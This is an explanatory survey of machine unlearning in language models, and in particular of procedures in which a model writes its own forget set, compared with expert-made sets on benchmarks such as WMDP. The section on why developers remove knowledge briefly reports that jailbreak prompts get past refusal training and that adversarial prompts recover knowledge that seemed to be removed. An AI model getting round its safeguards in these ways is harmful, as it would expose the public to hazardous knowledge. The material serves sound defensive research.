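# Can a language model define the boundaries of a concept it is asked to forget?

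## What does it mean for a model to forget a concept?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A large language model learns by predicting text from an enormous collection of documents, and it picks up whatever they contain, including school chemistry, the plots of novels, private addresses and some of what a person would need to build a weapon. This knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights that also carry everything else the model can do, so a developer cannot delete one piece of it directly. Unlearning methods instead train the model a little further, using a forget set (texts or questions that represent what should be removed) and a retain set (texts that represent what should be kept).

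Experts used to collect and filter the forget set for a subject such as biosecurity. Increasingly, a language model writes it instead. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the model a single keyword and have it do the rest. The text it writes then determines what counts as biosecurity in the training. Whether a model can set that boundary well depends first on what it would mean to forget a subject.

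### Why developers remove knowledge

The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for unlearning as well. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and attackers find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but a user who can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) may put the knowledge back. Li and colleagues therefore propose that a company hosting a closed model run unlearning after any fine-tuning by users and before the model answers the public. A jailbreak that got past the refusals would then yield nothing useful. Other motives for unlearning include privacy, copyright and the "right to be forgotten" in European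 data protection law.

The argument holds only if unlearning removes knowledge rather than hiding it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their unlearned models and recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are a small sample, though. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested six baseline methods on a different kind of target, knowledge about famous people, and found that fill-in-the-blank questions and adversarial prompts often recovered facts that had seemed to be gone.

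Removing knowledge from a model has a drawback that refusal does not. Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, and Li and colleagues concede that removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest keeping the unrestricted model available to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### From deleting documents to forgetting a concept

Unlearning began as the problem of removing the influence of specific records from a trained model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) gives the classical formulation for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into labelled classes. A developer has trained a model on a dataset and is asked to remove a subset of it. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on that subset and still performs well on the rest. The request lists the data to be forgotten, and the developer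 can judge success by comparing the result with a model retrained on the remaining data.

Even for classifiers, forgetting a whole class is harder than forgetting a random sample of images. The model has to lose every sign of the class, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny shows that existing methods leave traces in the probabilities the model assigns to neighbouring classes.

Outsiders who want to modify a language model usually cannot list the training documents to forget, because most companies that release open models keep those documents private. Jin and colleagues add that one piece of knowledge may come from many documents. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) measured how widely a single text can be spread across a training collection. In one collection, runs of five words matched 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matches came from at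 least 147 documents. The lyrics also turned up in unlikely places, such as a Python file and a restaurant review, so deleting the official lyrics page would miss most of the copies. Matches can also come from a different work. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matched text older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910, and deleting every match would delete the poem too.

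Unlike a song, a concept has no fixed text. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. Instance-level forgetting targets a specific statement, for example that a character in a novel is 16 years old. Domain-level forgetting targets everything that belongs to a subject, such as the Harry Potter universe or biosecurity, and nobody can list all of it in advance.

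The classical standard of success also stops making sense for large subjects. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask in *TOFU* what it would mean to forget a former president of the United States. A model never trained on any document mentioning one would lack much of modern history, which is presumably not what anyone making the request wants.

### The objective and the methods

Most current methods fit one formula, which Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both write out in nearly the same form:

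$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The forgetting loss is small when the model does badly on the forget set, or when its internal state on those texts differs enough from what it was before. The preserving loss is small when the model behaves on the retain set as it did before. The number α, which Li and colleagues include and others set to one, controls how much preservation counts relative to forgetting.

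This formula includes the forget set but not the target concept, meaning the subject the developer wants removed. If the developer wants to remove biosecurity and the forget set covers half of it, the formula has no term for the other half. Developers rely on the forgetting to generalise. *LACUNA* (2026) makes this explicit in its criteria for success: the model's output on the forget prompts should change substantially, the change should carry over to unseen rewordings of those prompts, behaviour on the retain set should stay similar, and the procedure should take fewer resources than retraining. The criteria do not require the change to carry over to different facts in the same subject, which is a much larger demand than carrying over to rewordings.

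The methods differ mainly in the forgetting loss.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of each text instead of raising it, and the loss does not define a stopping point. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which gradient ascent was usually the strongest baseline at suppressing harmful answers and the worst at preserving normal ones.

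Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self, and for a prompt *x* and an unwanted answer *y* the loss, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give it, is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. Once the model's probability for the answer has fallen well below the frozen copy's, the loss flattens towards zero and the pressure fades.

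Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, rather than its output words. It pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction on forget texts and keeps them close to those of the frozen model on retain texts. Li and colleagues first released the method as CUT, which computed directions from the difference between the model's activations when told that it is a novice in a topic and when told that it is an expert. CUT therefore used the concept's name in training, though the forget set still determined which texts the method acted on.

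Representation rerouting, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also acts on activations. It penalises any similarity in direction between the new and original activations on forget texts until the two are at right angles, and it keeps the activations on retain texts where they were.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, trains the model's next-word predictions towards those the original model would make if the writer of the text knew little about the concept. A further training term keeps the resulting text fluent.

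### Four benchmarks

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the first release's 4,157 questions using expert threat models, and the work cost more than $200,000. The questions are proxies that cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, to limit what publishing them reveals. The benchmark includes forget sets that experts made from research papers for biology and GitHub documents for cybersecurity. A model that has lost the knowledge should score near 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

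TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses invented subject matter instead. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They trained a model on all of these and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly what the model learned about each author and where it learned it. But the test is less realistic, because information about a real subject is scattered across many sources and overlaps with facts about other subjects.

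The targets in RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) are 200 famous people whom models already know about. Jin and colleagues supply only each target's name and a brief description, so whoever runs the benchmark has to come up with the forget and retain texts. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the model generate them. They test the result with 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about neighbouring knowledge, which is legitimate knowledge close to a target that the model should keep.

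Eldan and Russinovich introduced the Harry Potter task in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on the novels to try to make it unable to produce content about them. Afterwards, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". Maini and colleagues cite later work that found some of the knowledge had survived. Researchers still use the task because the subject is harmless, well known to models and large enough to count as a concept.

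### Where the boundary comes from

The word "biosecurity" does not come with a list of the knowledge it covers. Li and colleagues warn that a developer who misspecifies the knowledge to unlearn will "either delete too little or too much information".

Their own choices illustrate how much judgement the specification takes. They classed viral vector engineering as hazardous, although gene therapy depends on it, because they believed that wide public access would bring little benefit and might do harm. They mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols. For chemistry, they wrote questions but ran no unlearning because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. A reader could disagree with any of these decisions and still understand the word "biosecurity". The boundary depends on what the people requesting the removal want, and the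 term "intended scope" refers to everything they want removed and nothing else.

Jin and colleagues chose people as targets partly to avoid this difficulty, reasoning that a person has clearer boundaries than a hazardous ability. The boundaries of knowledge about a person are less clear. Stephen King is one of their example targets, and it is much easier to agree on who he is than on whether forgetting him includes forgetting the plot of *The Shining*. To find neighbouring knowledge, they followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page and then filtered the results by popularity and by GPT-4's analysis, so a model's judgement helped set the boundary there too.

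Xu and colleagues offer the most careful definition so far of what a complete forget set would be. They begin with a function φ, the domain indicator, which takes any text and returns the domain that it belongs to. For a target domain *q*, the "real" forget set is every text in the training collection *D* that φ assigns to *q*:

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{\,x \in D \mid \phi(x) = q\,\}$$

The "ideal" forget set adds every text outside the collection that carries the same information as some text inside it, which they write as x′ ~ x:

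$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \,\cup\, \{\,x' \notin D \mid \exists\, x \in D_f^{\text{real}},\; x' \sim x\,\}$$

This definition improves on the classical one by covering paraphrases, since removing the exact training sentences while leaving their rewordings intact would achieve little. But it leaves the concept's boundary unexplained, because it assumes a function φ that already identifies which texts belong, and finding such a function is the hard part. φ also returns only one domain per text, so a dual-use text, such as a paper on viral vectors, has to count as either biosecurity or medicine even though it belongs to both.

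The relation ~ raises a similar but smaller problem, because Xu and colleagues let it cover logical entailments as well as paraphrases. A sentence about a dangerous virus entails much ordinary biology that no one wants removed. The definition can also be too narrow, because it requires each added text to match a single training text. The ideal set therefore excludes any conclusion that follows only from combining two papers, even if it is the most dangerous thing the model could work out.

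The definition is still useful because it gives a target that a synthetic forget set can try to approximate. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ideal set to compare against. They estimate relevance by how close the generated texts are to the domain's keyword when both are represented as embeddings, which encode meaning as numbers, so they rely on the concept's name again to check its boundary.

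### Four things that can come apart

It helps to distinguish four things that people discussing unlearning often lump together as "the knowledge to be forgotten": the intended scope, what the target model (the model meant to forget) knows, what the forget set contains, and what the update changes.

The intended scope of a request to forget differs from what the model knows because no model learns everything. Kim and colleagues describe a person who discovers that a model reveals some of their personal details. The person can say what they want deleted but cannot see which details the model has memorised. Their request may leave out facts that the model knows and include facts that it never learned. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch forget-set misalignment. The facts that the model never learned are out-of-knowledge items. Training on them removes nothing but still changes the weights.

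Even when a request specifies exactly what to forget, the forget set can leave out relevant texts or include irrelevant ones, because a person or system still has to turn the request into a set of texts. Liu and colleagues considered it unrealistic to find a forget set that contains all harmful information.

The result of unlearning depends on the update method as well as the forget set. Jha and colleagues built forget sets by searching a training collection for text that overlapped with 50 songs and books, then gave the same sets to three update methods. Averaged over three models, the number of passages that the model could still reproduce fell by 10.5% under a simplified form of NPO, by 32.8% under RMU and by 98.2% under UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. However, UNDIAL also suppressed works that were not targeted, reducing their reproducible passages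 by 83.5%. The result of unlearning therefore does not by itself prove whether the forget set was good or poor.

Two quantities describe how well a forget set matches the knowledge to be removed, meaning the unwanted facts that the model actually knows. Coverage, which Kim and colleagues call recall, is the share of that knowledge that the forget set contains. Precision is the share of the forget set that belongs to that knowledge.

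Suppose a developer wants the target model to forget 100 facts, and the model knows 80 of them. The forget set has 60 items, and 45 of those are among the 80 facts the model knows.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{45}{80} \approx 56\% \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{45}{60} = 75\%$$

The forget set leaves out 35 facts that the model knows. The model may still forget them if the update spreads far enough, but Kim and colleagues found that making a model forget some facts about a person had almost no targeted effect on the others.

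Precision does not show what kind of items the remaining 15 are. They might all come from the 20 unwanted facts that the model never learned, in which case the developer asked for the right things but training on those items is at best wasted. Or they might be neighbouring knowledge, such as facts about vaccines, in which case the update works against something the developer wanted to keep.

The scores also depend on what the forget set is compared with. If all 15 are unwanted facts that the model never learned, an expert who compares the forget set only with the intended scope will find that all 60 items belong there, and will report a precision of 100% and a coverage of 60%. Both figures are higher than before, although the forget set still lacks the same 35 facts that the model knows. Both figures also count every fact equally, which can overstate the quality of a forget set for hazardous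 subjects, where one missing laboratory step may matter more than ten historical dates.

In TOFU, researchers can count the 80 facts because they taught them to the model. No one has such a list of facts for biosecurity, so researchers have to judge forget sets by indirect signs, such as the model's test scores after unlearning.

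## How does a model write its own forget set?

Anyone building a forget set for a broad subject has to choose which parts of the subject to cover, which texts to keep and how many are enough. Experts base these choices on an idea of what could go wrong. According to Zhu and colleagues, the experts who made WMDP first defined a threat model, used it to select subfields and categories of knowledge, and then found and filtered suitable databases. A language model given only the word "biosecurity" has no threat model to apply, so some other part of the procedure has to determine what belongs in the forget set.

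Nearly all the procedures published between 2024 and September 2026 include some quality checks. Most test whether an item is true, whether the model repeats it reliably, or whether it differs from the items already in the set. Few test whether the item belongs to the concept. Usually, whatever the model lists early on in response to a prompt containing the concept's name counts as part of the concept.

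### One prompt, one pass

In the simplest procedure, which goes back to the 2024 benchmark RWKU, the target model writes the forget text from a famous person's name and a short description. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as a single pass through handwritten templates. A passage counts as knowledge about the person because the model produced it in reply to a prompt about them.

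Xie and colleagues object that fixed templates and a single pass may capture only a narrow part of the model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues add that running text makes it hard to isolate the facts the model has memorised. A paragraph about an actor might contain two facts about the actor, one about a director and a general remark about Hollywood, and the training would target all of it.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the makers of WMDP) gives a conflicting account of RWKU's data. In this account, GPT-4 writes questions from Wikipedia passages, and an open model and human checkers then filter them. This fits the benchmark's test questions better than it fits the text that the target model writes. The difference matters because, in this account, Wikipedia and the human checkers help to set the boundary.

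In DirectQA, a later variant by Weitao Ma and colleagues, the target model writes questions and answers about a person, then checks them without an outside reference. Only the pairs it verifies stay in the forget set. This check can catch a wrong birthplace, but it doesn't determine whether a true fact about the person's employer belongs in the set.

### Writing from an outline

In August 2025, Zhu and colleagues published a pipeline modelled on writing a textbook, which was meant to cover a subject more systematically. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model separate from the models that are to forget, writes the text. It first lists 10 subdomains of the target domain. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four reader levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), which gives 800 points in total. It then writes five chapters on each point, and a program splits the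 resulting 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The fixed counts give every subdomain equal weight, at 400 chapters each, whether it is central to the danger or marginal. A quarter of the chapters are for elementary-school readers, although a child's introduction to biosecurity is unlikely to contain anything hazardous. The final selection by sentence length then changes these proportions. It keeps an average of five sentences per chapter, but chapters for PhD students probably supply more than chapters for children because their sentences are probably longer. Length also has no direct connection with the concept, so the selection can drop a short sentence that states the crucial step of a procedure and keep a long one about the history of public health.

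Zhu and colleagues built the outline to make the text more varied, and it does. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises as the texts in a set share more word sequences. For biosecurity, the score was 0.758 with the full pipeline and 0.880 without the bullet points. It rose to 0.899 when they also removed the reader levels, and to 0.930 when they then removed the subdomains. It is reasonable to want varied training data, but a set can also become more varied by straying from its subject.

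The boundary in this pipeline depends almost entirely on the first list. If GPT-4o-mini names vaccine development as a subdomain of biosecurity, the pipeline produces 400 chapters about it, and no later step filters out knowledge that the developer wanted the model to keep. A hazardous area missing from the list of 10 can enter the forget set only by accident, in a chapter about something else. Zhu and colleagues had two larger models compare samples from the finished sets for relevance to the domain, but they used this only as an evaluation and removed nothing.

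In BiForget, published in January 2026, Xu and colleagues kept the idea of an outline but had the target model write the text, arguing that an outside writer's text may not match what the target model knows. The target model first lists seeds, which are concepts, characters or other points in the domain, by default six per round. A program inserts the seeds into prompt templates, and the target model writes short answers and informative passages about each one. Xu and colleagues vary the output by sampling at four temperatures. At higher temperatures, the model departs more often from its most probable next word. They say the procedure uses no external models, although GPT-5 wrote the templates in advance.

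BiForget keeps a text if the domain indicator φ, the function from Xu and colleagues' definition of a domain, classifies it as in-domain. Their pseudocode lists φ as an input to the generating function, along with the prompt and the seed, and they describe the seeds as an anchor for the prompts that go with φ. This suggests that the target model's own list of topics shapes both the text and the filter. If so, the model could generate text on a topic it wrongly considers part of the domain, and the filter could keep it.

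Instead of a fixed count, BiForget uses a stopping rule based on diversity. The embedding model SimCSE represents each text *x* as a vector **h**(*x*). The diversity of a set Ω of *n* texts is the average distance between pairs:

$$\text{Dist}(\Omega) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}(x_i), \mathbf{h}(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

After every batch, the program compares this average with its value at the previous check and stops the writing if the change is less than 0.001. Xu and colleagues treat the levelling-off as a sign that the set covers the domain.

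That inference is weak, because each new batch changes the average less as the set grows. Suppose a set holds 5,000 texts at an average distance of 0.58, and the next batch contains 50 texts on a subtopic missing from the set, with an average distance of 0.62 from the other texts. Only about 2% of all pairs now involve a new text, so the overall average rises by about 0.0008 and the program stops, even though the model has just found something new. The rule also gives the same result whether the model has exhausted a domain or keeps returning to the same part of it.

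A second stage of BiForget uses adversarial probing, with a fixed budget of 2,000 samples, to bring out material that ordinary questions miss. One part of this stage keeps an item only if the model assigns its words a high enough probability, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. This tests what the model knows, so it helps exclude items outside its knowledge, but it does not help separate biosecurity from ordinary medicine.

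BiForget also has a mode for forgetting specific statements. In this mode, the person making the request has already defined the boundary, and the target model only rephrases each statement.

### Searching for instructions that score well

In September 2025, Xie and colleagues introduced a method that optimises the prompt so that the target model produces text that is both varied and relevant to the forgetting target. The candidates are soft prompts, strings of numbers that take the place of written words. A search algorithm called NeuralUCB trains a small neural network to predict each candidate's score, and it tries candidates whose predicted scores are high or still uncertain.

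The score combines relevance τ and diversity *v* in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an instruction that produces varied but unfocused text still gets a low score. The balance between the two parts depends on the weight α and on the scales of their scores. Diversity is measured with the Vendi score, which is roughly a count of distinct items. For a hundred sentences, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common.

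The search runs in two nested loops. The inner loop tries many instructions and gives each a diversity score, which measures how different its output is from the data already collected. The model then uses the best instruction to generate a batch of responses, which are added to the forget set. The outer loop repeats this process, comparing new outputs with the enlarged set. Xie and colleagues ran three outer rounds for toxicity and for coding. In their third task, making a model unable to recognise names of people in a text, they judged that the diversity score did not apply and prompted the model directly.

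A scorer outside the target model measures relevance. For coding, Xie and colleagues used the share of generated programs that pass a set of tests. For toxicity, they give the example of a model that scores how toxic a text is. The scorer defines the concept for the purposes of the search. If programs have to pass tests to count as relevant, then "coding ability" means writing code that works and excludes knowledge of how to discuss or review code. The scorer ranks instructions by their output but does not check each response, so the weaker responses to a winning instruction enter the set along with the good ones.

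Xie and colleagues call the need for a scorer a mild assumption, since anyone who unlearns something needs a metric to evaluate the result. This is persuasive for toxicity, where the same kind of classifier can rate a training text and a finished model's output. It is less persuasive for biosecurity, because WMDP's multiple-choice questions measure whether a model has lost knowledge but cannot score a paragraph. A developer would need a separate way to judge which paragraphs belong in the forget set. If a developer does use one scorer for both selection and evaluation, any kind of harmful text it fails to recognise will be missing from the forget set and will also go unnoticed in the evaluation.

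The method also needs existing prompts, not just a concept's name. Xie and colleagues took prompts from existing datasets, discarded the responses and had the target model write new ones. For toxicity, this yielded 89,497 samples. For coding, they used MBPP, a collection of programming problems, and got 1,009 distinct solutions, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original. The people who compiled those datasets had already decided what kinds of situation count as examples. Xie and colleagues themselves chose mathematics problems as the retain set, because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons.

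### Extracting one fact at a time

People and events lend themselves to a more orderly treatment, because much of what a model knows about them breaks down into separate facts. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). They define a concept as the set *U* of all such triplets in which the target appears as subject or object. A model has forgotten the concept if it never supplies one of these facts that the prompt did not already contain. In symbols, for every prompt *x* and every triplet *t* in *U*,

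$$t \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; t \notin g\big(x \oplus M(x)\big)$$

where *M*(*x*) is the model's output, ⊕ joins the prompt and output into one text, and *g* extracts the triplets from a text. They suggest GPT-4o for the role of *g*, so even the definition relies on a model when someone applies it.

This is the clearest boundary in any of the procedures, because a fact belongs to the concept if and only if its triplet includes the target. It is also narrow. For example, the fact that Hogwarts has four houses is not part of the concept "Harry Potter", because its triplet does not include him. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only facts one step from the target, and they leave procedural knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, to later work.

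The procedure for collecting triplets has three steps. First, the target model lists facts about the target in triplet format. A program starts each new line with the target's name, so the target is the subject of every triplet. This keeps the model on topic, but it excludes facts in which the target is the object, even though the definition includes them. It also makes the model complete the line whether or not it has anything true to add, so in the second step a copy of the model from before unlearning judges whether each triplet is true, and the program discards those it rejects. Third, the same copy turns each remaining triplet into ten sentences. The program splits each sentence after the target's name, and training penalises only the words that follow.

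Yamashita and colleagues' case study of Jesus Christ shows that the truth check does not keep out marginal facts. The early triplets included his birthplace, his mother and the Sermon on the Mount. The last ones included how many languages the Bible has been translated into and that art depicts him in various forms. GPT-4 accepted these as correct but rated them 2 on a scale of centrality from 1 to 5. Whether the number of Bible translations is part of the concept of Jesus is a question about the boundary, and the procedure includes it because the statement is true and starts with his name.

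The model drifts towards marginal facts because it writes new triplets in every round of unlearning, and once it has lost the central facts it writes less central ones. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that developers could stop when centrality falls, but they did not build this into the method. They tested the model every five epochs, up to 50, and took the first point at which it failed every test question about the target. For real people, many of those questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so an external list determined how far the process went.

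Yamashita and colleagues also tried a version in which the program supplies the relation as well as the name, working through a list of relation types such as place of birth and occupation. The model then produced far more of the target's known facts. However, the people who compile the list now partly decide what goes into the forget set, and the researchers note that people may not be able to specify every relation in advance. The method also trains on ordinary descriptions of the target, which the original model writes once at the start without a comparable check.

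Li and colleagues' method, MAGE, which appeared in April 2026, replaces the question of truth with one of frequency. They wanted people to be able to request forgetting without handing over sensitive text, which can leak and which a company cannot easily audit. A request contains only a name or a short description. The program prompts the target model 10 times about that person and extracts the entities from each answer. Each entity *v* then gets a score,

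$$s(v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[v \in \text{Entities}(y_i)\big]$$

which is the share of the *N* answers *y* that mention it. Entities that reach a threshold become neighbours of the target in a graph. The threshold is 0.2 for real people and 0.3 for TOFU's invented authors. The program then prompts the model about how each neighbour relates to the target, adds the entities that recur, and stops after two steps outward for real people or three for the invented ones.

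To turn the graph into training data, the program takes random walks through it, 200 for a real person and 20 for an invented author. The walks favour strong links but give less weight to entities they have already visited. For each pair of adjacent entities, the target model writes a sentence connecting them to the target and then a question whose answer is the target's name. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about who released the song "Blank Space", with the answer Taylor Swift. Training penalises only the answer, so the model should stop naming Swift in that context but may well still know that the song exists.

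MAGE is unusual in writing material for both sides of the boundary. It also takes walks that start from the target's neighbours and avoid the target, and uses the resulting questions to protect nearby knowledge. If the target is Taylor Swift, a question about an Ed Sheeran album can enter the protected set because Sheeran is close to her in the graph and the walk never passes through her.

How often a model mentions something is a sensible sign that the model has memorised it, but a poor guide to what a person wants removed. In the graphs for Taylor Swift, "american" was a strong neighbour in all three models that Li and colleagues compared, though it hardly sets her apart. Relying on frequency can also leave out rare facts that matter. If a model mentions a person's home address in one answer out of 20, the chance that it appears in at least two of 10 independent answers is about 9%. The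 address would usually be missing from the graph, although it may be the reason for the request. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues required the forget set to cover at least roughly 90% of the graph, but this measures completeness only against what the prompting found.

CONFS, which Kim and colleagues published in September 2026, combines recall with follow-up questions and a consistency check. The target model first generates claims about a person from the name alone. GPT-4o converts these claims into triplets and splits any that contain several facts, such as a degree in a certain subject from a certain university.

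The program uses the follow-up questions when the object of a triplet has attributes of its own. If the model outputs that a person wrote a certain book, for example, the program prompts it for the year of publication. The program adds the answer to the set as another fact, or stops that line of questioning if the answer is "unknown". GPT-4o then writes one question for each fact, or two if a follow-up added an attribute.

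Finally, the target model answers each question several times. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions compares the answers, and the program keeps the item if the average probability of a contradiction is below 0.7, which is a lenient threshold.

Kim and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing for memorisation, not truth. If the model consistently gives the wrong birthplace for someone, the item stays in the forget set, because the model would give a user the same answer. They rely on the model's behaviour partly because a researcher without the training data would have to infer whether it included a given text. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that such inference performs little better than chance on language models.

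This check deals with out-of-knowledge items, but the scope of the concept depends on earlier steps, which determine what the target model mentions when given the name and which objects qualify for a follow-up. For example, the publication year of *The Shining* would count as knowledge about Stephen King if the model could supply it consistently. A person who wanted a model to forget King might agree, but the procedure has no step for confirming this.

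### Judging text instead of writing it

A model can also help set the boundary by selecting existing text. As a comparison for their textbook sets, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out relevant samples from The Pile and TxT360, two large collections of training text. A passage on an obscure method can enter the set this way even if the model would never have written about it. But the selection can only be as good as the collection, and a single label of "relevant" does not separate hazardous knowledge from the ordinary science around it.

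The unlearning method ELM uses the model's judgement in a more graded way, during the training itself. It compares the probability the original model gives a text *x* in two contexts, one describing a writer who is an expert on the concept and one describing a novice. It then trains the model towards a new distribution:

$$P^{*}(x) \;\propto\; P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

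By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text. The model therefore acts as its own classifier, and η controls how strongly the classification changes the probability of each word. Suppose η is 1 and the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.20 as the next word. If the term's probability is 0.30 in the expert context and 0.10 in the novice context, its weight falls to about 0.07 before rescaling. An everyday word that is equally likely in both contexts keeps its weight.

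The other procedures target every item in the forget set. ELM can suppress a sentence about vaccines less than a sentence about making a pathogen more dangerous, even when both are in the set, if the model associates the second more strongly with expertise in the target concept. The people who write the two descriptions also have some control over the boundary. One weakness is that experts and novices also differ in vocabulary and style, so the ratio may partly reflect how technical a text sounds.

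ELM still needs a forget set, and it can evaluate only the passages in that set. Zhu and colleagues trained it on expert-made, textbook, keyword and filtered sets in turn, as they did with the other unlearning methods.

### The procedures compared

The table summarises the procedures in which a model writes the forget data. Only BiForget's filter and the outside scorer in the instruction search directly assess whether text fits the target.

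| Procedure | Input required | Which model writes | Who or what filters | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU prompting (2024) | Person's name and short description | Target model | No separate filter | After one pass |
| Textbook pipeline (August 2025) | Domain name | GPT-4o-mini | A program, by sentence length | After 4,000 chapters |
| Instruction search (September 2025) | Dataset prompts and a relevance scorer | Target model | Outside scorer and diversity score, which select instructions | After three outer rounds |
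| Knowledge triplets (September 2025) | Entity's name | Target model, again in each round | Copy of the original model, by truth | When the model fails all test questions, or at 50 epochs |
| BiForget (January 2026) | Domain name and templates from GPT-5 | Target model | In-domain filter φ | When diversity levels off and the probing budget is spent |
| MAGE memory graph (April 2026) | Name or short description | Target model | A program, by how often an entity recurs | After two or three steps outward and a fixed number of walks |
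| CONFS (September 2026) | Person's name | Target model recalls facts, GPT-4o writes questions | Contradiction model, by consistency | When follow-up questions run out or return "unknown" |

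## Do model-written forget sets work as well as expert-made ones?

On some models and subjects, a model-written forget set lowers test scores as much as an expert-made one, with a similar loss of general ability. On another model of almost the same size, the same set can lower scores only half as much.

### The textbook sets

A fair comparison changes the forget set and keeps the target model, unlearning method and tests fixed. Zhu and colleagues came close to this with their textbook sets. They applied three unlearning methods (RMU, representation rerouting and ELM) to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. For every combination, they tried a range of training settings and averaged the results of the three best.

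To decide which settings were best, they calculated a utility:

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

Here *S_f* is the percentage change in accuracy on the hazardous questions the model should fail, and *S_r* is the average percentage change in accuracy on three general tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). The two are weighted equally, so an average fall of 10% on the general tests cancels out a 10% fall on the hazardous questions.

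For biology, the expert-made set is WMDP's collection of research papers. The keyword set contains 20,000 key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed after being prompted for subdomains of biosecurity. The filtered set contains existing texts filtered for "Biology" rather than "biosecurity", so it is a weak test of what filtering can do. The table gives the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, in percent. Guessing would score about 25.

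| Forget set | Mistral, RMU | Mistral, rerouting | Mistral, ELM | Llama3, RMU | Llama3, rerouting | Llama3, ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Expert-made | 30.9 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Textbook | 30.9 | 31.8 | 34.0 | 49.2 | 37.7 | 45.0 |
| Filtered | 31.7 | 37.5 | 30.6 | 56.7 | 26.8 | 39.6 |
| Keyword | 45.7 | 37.5 | 52.2 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 51.3 |

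Under RMU, the expert and textbook sets tied on Mistral, but on Llama3 the expert set removed about 94% of the accuracy above chance, the textbook set about 47%, and the keyword set none. On the utility measure that Zhu and colleagues report, the expert set scored highest in five of the six comparisons and averaged 22.5, against 17.8 for the textbook set and 8.7 for the keyword set. The exception was ELM on Llama3, where the textbook set produced more forgetting but also lowered MMLU to 50.9%, compared with 60.9% for the expert set.

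GPT-4o-mini wrote both the textbook and keyword sets, each with 20,000 items, and presumably had the same information about biosecurity both times. Only the prompts and the form of the text differed, yet under RMU, Llama3 forgot roughly half with one set and nothing with the other. A poor result for one of these sets therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini lacked the relevant knowledge.

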